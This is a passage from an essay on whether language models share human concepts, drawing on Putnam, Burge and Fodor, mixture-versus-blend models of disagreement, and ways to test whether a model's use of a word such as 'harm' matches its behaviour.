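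This is right about pretraining. A text that begins like a botany lesson should make "fruit" a more likely word for a tomato. But one blurred concept can produce the same distribution of single answers as several sharp ones. For every container between 1.2 and 1.8, for example, coin flips would match the population's distribution of answers.

To test for a mixture, we can give the model one of a person's answers and see how its prediction of the next one changes. If a population has several groups k, the right prediction is

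P(next answer | earlier answers) = Σₖ P(k | earlier answers) × P(next answer | k)

P(k | earlier answers) is proportional to the size of the group times the probability that its members would give those earlier answers. Suppose people follow their own boundary 90 percent of the time and slip otherwise. The table shows the probability that someone will call the container with a ratio of 1.7 a bowl:

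| Model | No earlier answer | After "bowl" for 1.3 | After "cup" for 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, with the same rate of slips | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixture | 50% | 82% | 18% |

A language model might produce something like the bottom row by repeating the last word it saw. Sports make a better test, because Verheyen and Storms found one group that was more inclined to call darts a sport than hiking. If people differed only in how strict they are, learning that someone rejects hiking could never make it more likely that they accept darts. If the model's probability for darts goes up after it learns that someone rejects hiking, the explanation is a difference in criteria rather than strictness or copying.

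This test shows that a model's answers behave like a mixture, but not how the model produces them. Changing the model's internal vectors would give stronger evidence. Researchers could look for a direction that separates people who go by exertion from people who go by rules, and move the vectors along it. If the model's answers about hiking, darts and other activities not used to find the direction all shifted as they do between the two groups of people, the model would have something like a switch between two concepts. If only its answers about darts changed, the direction would be specific to darts.

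The evidence so far is indirect. Spectrum Tuning found that ordinary post-training often makes models worse at predicting a source's next output from its earlier ones, so a mixture of concepts may be easier to find in a pretrained model. The subjects that Murthy and colleagues simulated rarely formed groups, which suggests one blurred concept, but the prompts supplied only personas or stray sentences. A person's earlier answers are much better evidence of which concept they have, and a model might hold several separate concepts that a persona fails to bring out.

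## When a model counts as sharing someone's concept

A blend that divides cups from bowls where nobody else does seems to have a concept of its own. So does a model whose answers follow a majority pattern that no single person holds. The argument that such models share nobody's concept has three premises:

1. To share a human concept is to have the same concept as some human.
2. Which concept someone has depends on how they classify things and what they infer about them.
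3. Models that track the majority, or that blend many people's concepts, classify things as no human does.

If all three are true, these models don't share anyone's concept, no matter how often they agree with people. Whether the third is true depends on how people differ. Philosophers had reasons to reject the first two long before language models existed.

The second premise suits both people who think a concept is an ability and people who think it is a mental representation that gets its content from its role in inferences.

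### Having a concept and misapplying it

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had exactly the same thing in mind for both trees. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and only elms, as everyone else's does, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

Putnam's explanation is that speakers divide the work of using a language. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. The wearer needs the word "gold" but doesn't need to know the test, because she can rely on someone who knows it.

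He also imagined a planet much like Earth where the words "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are swapped and the pots are made of molybdenum. Suppose only an expert can tell the two metals apart. Two speakers who know no metallurgy, one on each planet, could then think the same things about "aluminum" and classify every pot the same way, but one would be talking about aluminum and the other about molybdenum.

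Strictly, these examples are about the meanings of words. Putnam used "concept" for what is in a speaker's head, and concluded that meanings can't be concepts in that sense. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument to what people think, using an example in three steps:

1. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.
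2. Now imagine the same patient, with the same body, experiences and words, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments like the one in his thigh.
3. In that community, neither he nor anyone around him uses the word to mean arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief.

A review of *Foundations of Mind*, a volume of Burge's essays, explains how his view differs from Putnam's. Putnam's slogan was that meanings aren't in the head. Burge holds that the thoughts themselves differ, even though part of what makes them different lies outside the thinker.

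If Burge is right, the second premise fails in both directions. The patient shares the concept of arthritis with his doctor even though they classify the pain in his thigh differently, and the two versions of the patient classify everything alike but have different concepts.

A defender of the premise could say that the patient has a private concept that does apply to his thigh. But then it is hard to explain why he accepts that he was wrong, since someone with a private concept should reply that the doctor uses the word differently. The shopper who sorts food botanically would probably not react like him. If told that most people call a tomato a vegetable, she might say that she already knew that and still wanted no tomatoes.

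Some of the 40 people who call the tomato a fruit may share the majority's concept and be misapplying it, while others may have a different concept. The first group would give up their answer when corrected, and the second would stand by it. Asking everyone twice doesn't separate the groups, because people can repeat a mistake as consistently as an answer that reflects a different concept. Researchers would have to tell people how others use the word and see who changes their mind.

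Deference also requires someone to defer to. Putnam says that "chair" involves no division of labor, and the same is probably true of "cup", "bowl" and "sport", since no one is an expert on which containers are really bowls. Burge's standard is broader than expert knowledge, because dictionaries and informed laypeople help set it. But if usage splits 60–40 and both sides know it, neither can correct the other by appealing to common usage. Deference therefore explains how people share a concept of arthritis despite their mistakes, but it does little to explain whether people share a concept for many of the words they stay divided on.

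### Whether a model defers

A model might share a concept with people even while misapplying it, as Burge's patient does. *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* argues that Burge must accept that two people express the same concept if they would defer to the same understanding of it. The paper counts this against Burge, but the same condition could be used to test whether a model shares someone's concept.

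Suppose a model says thigh pain can be arthritis. A researcher could present a doctor's correction and check whether the model changes both that answer and related ones, such as which treatments might help. The researcher would then need to try a false correction, or the same correction from someone with no relevant expertise. A model that accepts every correction isn't deferring to a standard. It would call a tomato a fruit for one user and a vegetable for the next, with no basis for counting either answer as a mistake.

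Most models don't retain a correction after the conversation ends, and may make the same mistake the next day. This needn't stop them from sharing a person's concept. Burge points out that his patient's belief would still have been about arthritis if he had died right after telling the doctor his fear. A person's concept depends on the community he already belongs to, even if he dies before learning from it.

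It's harder to say whether a model belongs to a linguistic community. Putnam describes "structured cooperation" between experts and other speakers. A model learns "gold" from text that jewelers and their customers wrote, and this may be enough for the word to refer to gold when the model produces it. Putnam learned the word "molybdenum" without knowing whether anyone could make pots from the metal. But he presumably meant to talk about whatever metal other people call by that name, and it's unclear whether a model means to talk about anything.

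None of the scores that compare models with label distributions measure whether a model shares someone's concept, because two models could give the same answers to every survey question and only one of them might accept the right corrections.

### Concepts have to be public

Another objection to the second premise is that it would leave people with hardly any shared concepts. Fodor (1998), in *Unphilosophical Introduction*, sets out five conditions that any theory of concepts must meet. As Stainton and Viger (2000) list them, one is that concepts are public, meaning that many people can and do share them. The other four are that concepts are mental particulars, that things fall under them, that they combine into thoughts and that people learn quite a lot of them.

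Fodor thinks he shares the concept of food with Aristotle and the concept of a house with a four-year-old. He argues that if everyone else's concept of water were different from his, only he would ever have wanted a drink of water. "Thirsty people seek water" would then be true only of him, and psychology would have no such generalizations.

If sharing a concept required exactly the same answers every time, most people wouldn't even share the concepts they had an hour earlier, because people don't repeat all of their own answers. Fodor expects the same problem for anyone who thinks concepts vary freely between people.

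He also says that if an experiment distinguishes his concept of a dog from Aristotle's, we have strong reason to doubt that it measures concepts. He would presumably say the same about the experiments that found many variants of "penguin". That is plausible for "penguin", since people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy still apply the word to the same birds. It's less plausible for "vegetable", because Fodor holds that a concept can't change what it applies to and stay the same concept. If the cook's word "vegetable" applies to tomatoes and the botanist's doesn't, they have two concepts by his own standard.

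Fodor does allow for error. He separates what a concept applies to from how its holder recognizes those things, so someone can fail to recognize a cat in perfect light and still have the concept of a cat. On this view, a blend that draws its boundary at a ratio of 1.5 might have the ordinary concept of a cup and some mistaken opinions about wide ones, or it might have a different concept and no mistaken opinions. To decide between these, we would need to know what its concept applies to, which we can't learn from its classifications alone.

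Fodor's account may not meet his own condition either. He distinguishes concepts of the same thing, such as the Morning Star and the Evening Star, by the mental symbols that carry them. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, argues that people can't share concepts distinguished this way. The problem would be at least as bad for a language model, because nobody can check whether a pattern of activity in a network is the same symbol as something in a human brain.

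### Whether a similar concept is enough

The obvious way to avoid these problems is to weaken the first premise and require only a concept similar enough to someone's. Fodor quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who thought that sameness of meaning was a kind of similarity, like the relation between a sentence and a good translation of it. Rane and colleagues set the practical standard that talking with an AI system should work as well as talking with another person. Zhengmian Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who tells a friend that avocados are edible. The friend has never seen one, but a few examples are usually enough for her to draw a boundary around the concept close enough for shopping.

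This weaker premise reverses the conclusion for blends. By squared distance, the average of people's judgments is closer to those judgments than they are to each other, so a blend would share a concept with everyone more fully than people share one with each other.

A concept can also be similar to two others that aren't similar to each other. Suppose two concepts of a bowl count as shared when their boundaries are no more than 0.3 apart. The blend at 1.5 then shares a concept with people who switch at 1.2 and with people who switch at 1.8. But these two groups don't share one with each other, so there is no single "human concept" that the blend shares.

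Fodor's main objection is that similarity depends on identity. Suppose two people agree that George Washington was the first president and cut down a cherry tree, but disagree about whether he wore false teeth. Their concepts of Washington seem similar because most of their beliefs about him are the same. Fodor argues that if they literally share those beliefs, the account relies on identity of content after all. If their beliefs are merely similar, the account still has to explain what makes beliefs similar, which was the original question.

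Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, add that similarity couldn't replace identity even if someone could define it. We usually explain an action by saying that a person wanted something, believed the act would bring it about, and therefore tried to do it. What the person wanted has to be the same as what the act was supposed to bring about. An imitation diamond is very similar to a real one, but someone who wants diamonds doesn't necessarily want imitations. Things are always similar in some particular respect, which may not be the one that matters, as when a landscape with a tiger in it looks much like one without.

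The respect in which things are similar can also change when concepts combine. Cats and leopards are similar because both are felines, and leopards and explosions are similar because both are dangerous, but cats and explosions have little in common. Fodor and Lepore conclude that a theory based on similarity can't explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. Mismatches can also accumulate when an instruction contains several concepts. If two speakers agree on 90 percent of cases for each of five concepts, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five only 59 percent of the time.

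The philosopher Paul Churchland disagreed with Fodor and Lepore about similarity. He treated a concept as a position in a space with many dimensions, where concepts are similar if their positions are close. In his example, each face has a position that depends on features such as the width of the nose. Fodor and Lepore replied that this works only for two people whose spaces have the same dimensions. If one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara, their spaces have different dimensions and the distance between their concepts of Nebraska is undefined.

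Fodor and Lepore report that Churchland answered with a measure by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that compares networks of different sizes. Researchers show both networks the same items and record how far apart each network places every pair. For ten photographs, each network yields 45 distances. If the two lists of distances are strongly correlated, the networks arrange the photographs similarly, even if one has a hundred neurons and the other a million.

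Fodor and Lepore call this a confusion. The dimensions of Churchland's original space stood for properties, such as being red, but those in the new measure stand for the activity of neurons. Even if two brains arranged their states in the same way, that wouldn't show that the matching states mean the same thing.

That seems right. When only the wolves stand in snow, a network that detects wolves and one that detects snow could arrange the photographs identically. But Churchland's answer does weaken the dilemma about Washington, because the measure requires the two networks to see the same photographs, not to share any beliefs. Nobody in this dispute doubts that two observers can see the same photograph. Most comparisons between people and language models also start from shared items, such as the same tomatoes or the same pairs of animals. Similarity on those items is well defined without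 any shared contents, though it leaves open how either side would classify the next item.

### The cases that come up

The third premise can also fail when people differ only in their cut-offs, because a model that matches the majority judgment then classifies exactly as the person with the median cut-off does.

Even when nobody matches the majority on everything, many people may match it on the items that matter to them. If each person has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing with the majority on each item, hardly anyone matches it on every item in a set of 36, but 33 percent do in a set of five. Fewer people match it when the items that matter are the disputed ones. If each of the five splits 60–40, only 8 percent match the majority on all five.

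A blend can go unnoticed too. If every mug in a kitchen is less than 1.2 times as wide as it is tall, and every bowl is more than 1.8 times as wide as it is tall, the blend, the two groups of people and the majority all give the same answers. They differ only on containers between those two ratios.

Whether it is fair to ignore such containers depends on how someone will use the claim that a model shares a concept. Someone who wants help with washing up can ignore them, but someone who wants to know what the model will do in unfamiliar situations can't, because two concepts that have always applied to the same things may differ there.

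### Four models and four tests

Four tests follow from these objections, and the table shows how four kinds of model do on them. The mixture in the table can use one person's concept for a whole conversation.

| Model | Classifies as some person does | Accepts correction from those who set the standard | Is as close to people as they are to each other | Agrees with some person on the cases that come up |
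|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-tracker | Only if somebody holds the majority pattern | Its survey answers don't show this | Yes | Often |
| Item-by-item sampler | No, it contradicts itself too often | Its survey answers don't show this | Yes, exactly | Reliably only where people are unanimous |
| Blend | Not if people fall into camps on either side of it | Its survey answers don't show this | Yes | Unless the cases fall on both sides of its boundary |
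| Mixture | Yes, once it has adopted someone's concept | Its survey answers don't show this | Yes | Yes |

To pass the first test, a model must agree with a person about as often as that person repeats her own answer when asked again. The sampler fails this test on most divided items. When people split 80–20, it repeats its own answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for participants in the similarity experiment. It would pass only in a population whose members change their answers as often as it does.

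All four models pass the third test. The blend passes because it is an average. The sampler, which answers each question at random according to the survey shares, agrees with a random person as often as two random people agree with each other. The mixture does at least as well, since it gives some person's answers. Because the sampler passes, the test is too weak to show that a model shares a concept.

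The choice between the four tests matters even if each column defines its own sense of "sharing a concept". People use the claim that a model shares their concept to predict what the model will do, and only the first and last tests directly support such predictions. *Concepts* considers a similar suggestion about the word "concept", which is to call mental representations concepts₁, abilities concepts₂ and abstract meanings concepts₃. It objects that the same move could make any real dispute look like a dispute about words. Creationists and biologists, for example, could agree to talk about two kinds of "human", one with primate ancestors and one without.

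### The pollster

The mixture does best in the table, but its ability to adopt anyone's concept raises a question about which concept is its own.

Suppose a pollster knows from her surveys that 60 percent of people call a tomato a vegetable, but she classifies food by botany. If a client asks what the next survey will find, she says 60 percent, and if a child asks what a tomato is, she says it's a fruit. Her answers are consistent because the one about tomatoes doesn't depend on how people talk, whereas her forecast would become false if they changed how they talk. Even if her forecast matched the survey exactly, with a total variation distance of zero, she would still disagree with the 60 percent.

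She can also work for people whose concept she doesn't share, because she can understand it without adopting it. If a cook asks her to bring vegetables, she can bring tomatoes, because she knows he counts them as vegetables.

She might know only a list of foods with a percentage beside each, and so be unable to say how people would classify a food that no survey has covered. Or she might understand that some people sort foods by their use in the kitchen and others by botany, and be able to work out how each group would classify an unfamiliar pod. Then she seems to have both concepts, in the sense that she can apply either, but she uses only one when she speaks for herself.

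A model can accurately estimate how people's answers are distributed without sharing their concept, just as a pollster can. GPT-4's stated percentages were much closer to people's answers than its own next-word probabilities were, as we would expect from one speaker who is well informed about others. The gap between its estimates and its own answers isn't necessarily a flaw. If a pollster finds that six in ten people call a tomato a vegetable, we don't expect the pollster to call it one six times out of ten.

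Researchers could use new items to test which form a model's knowledge takes. For example, they could describe an invented food, ask the model how cooks and botanists would each classify it, and compare its answers with those of real cooks and botanists. To learn which concept the model itself uses, they would have to give it a task that doesn't mention anyone's opinion, such as sorting a shopping list.

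### Whether a model has one concept to compare

The pollster would sort the shopping list and answer the child by the same concept. A model might not. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, measured the same 30 concepts, 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, in three ways:

- **Features:** Belgian students listed the features of many things in Dutch, and four raters then judged which features applied to which things. Two things are similar if they have many features in common.
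- **Triplets:** 18 American workers saw a target word and chose which of two other words was closer to it in meaning, 200 times each.
- **Ratings:** 10 American workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers used each task to calculate how far apart the 30 things were, then measured how much of the variation in one set of distances another set could explain. The human results agreed well despite the different languages and methods. Features and triplets shared 96 percent of the variation, features and ratings 84 percent, and triplets and ratings 72 percent.

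OpenAI's GPT-3 did the same tasks. Its features and triplets shared 72 percent, equal to the lowest human figure, but its ratings shared less than half with either of the others. The distances based on GPT-3's features accounted for 89 percent of the variation in people's similarity ratings, so they predicted those ratings far better than they predicted GPT-3's own.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual core, because a language model computes the representation of each word from the text around it. Asking models to reason step by step brought them closer to people but made only some of them more consistent across tasks.

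The comparison favors people in one respect, because a different group did each of the three human tasks and the researchers pooled the answers within each group, which removes much of what is peculiar to individuals. The study therefore shows that the average concepts of three groups agree, but not that any one person's judgments are consistent across tasks. The choice of items also helps. The largest difference in all the human results was between tools and reptiles, so part of the 96 percent comes from everyone knowing that tools and reptiles are different.

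GPT-3 is also several generations old, and the result is now useful mainly for the method behind it. Newer models can still answer differently when a question changes slightly, as they did when asked for "a gemstone" or "a precious stone". If a model sorts tomatoes one way in a recipe and another way in a quiz, the second premise implies that it has at least two concepts, and any comparison with a person has to specify the task. But people's answers also depend partly on the task, as the typicality ratings for the tomato suggested. A defender of Burge or Fodor could say that the person and the model each have a single concept and draw on different information about it at different times.

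### Reading a model's goals from words

The same questions arise when someone describes a model's goal with a word such as "harm". Suppose half the population calls financial advice harmful when it carries more than a 10 percent chance of wiping out someone's savings, and the other half only when the chance is above 50 percent. A model with a blended concept sets the threshold at 30 percent. Telling people that this model "avoids giving harmful advice" would mislead both halves. The cautious half would call it harmful to recommend an investment with a 20 percent risk or one with a 40 percent risk, and the other half would call neither recommendation harmful. The model recommends the first investment, which surprises the cautious half, and refuses to recommend the second, which surprises the other half.

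If the model used the majority's concept, the report would at least be accurate for the majority. With a mixture of concepts, the report is incomplete until someone specifies whose concept of harm the model applies. In a conversation, the model can apply the user's concept, but when it acts alone on behalf of many people, the choice of concept becomes part of its goal.

If deferring to correction is enough, a model can more easily qualify as having the concept of harm, but knowing that it qualifies helps us less in predicting what it will do. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, yet someone relying on the dictionary definition would not predict that he would complain of arthritis in his thigh. Similarly, a model that accepted the right corrections could count as trying to avoid harm while misjudging which acts are harmful. Its willingness to accept correction is reassuring if someone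 corrects it before it acts. Otherwise, anyone who wants to predict its behavior needs to know how it classifies particular acts.

Asking the model to label those acts may not be enough, because it might answer as the pollster does for her clients. A high score on a test of which acts people call harmful shows that the model knows how people use the word, but whatever guides its choices may sort acts differently. Researchers could check this on the acts that divide people by comparing the model's labels with what it does when the same act comes up during a task. If it labels advice with a 20 percent risk as harmful but recommends the investment to a client, then it was probably reporting how people talk, or it has the concept but gives it little weight. Testing many acts with risks above and below 20 percent would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that uses another boundary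 should change its behavior sharply at some other level of risk.
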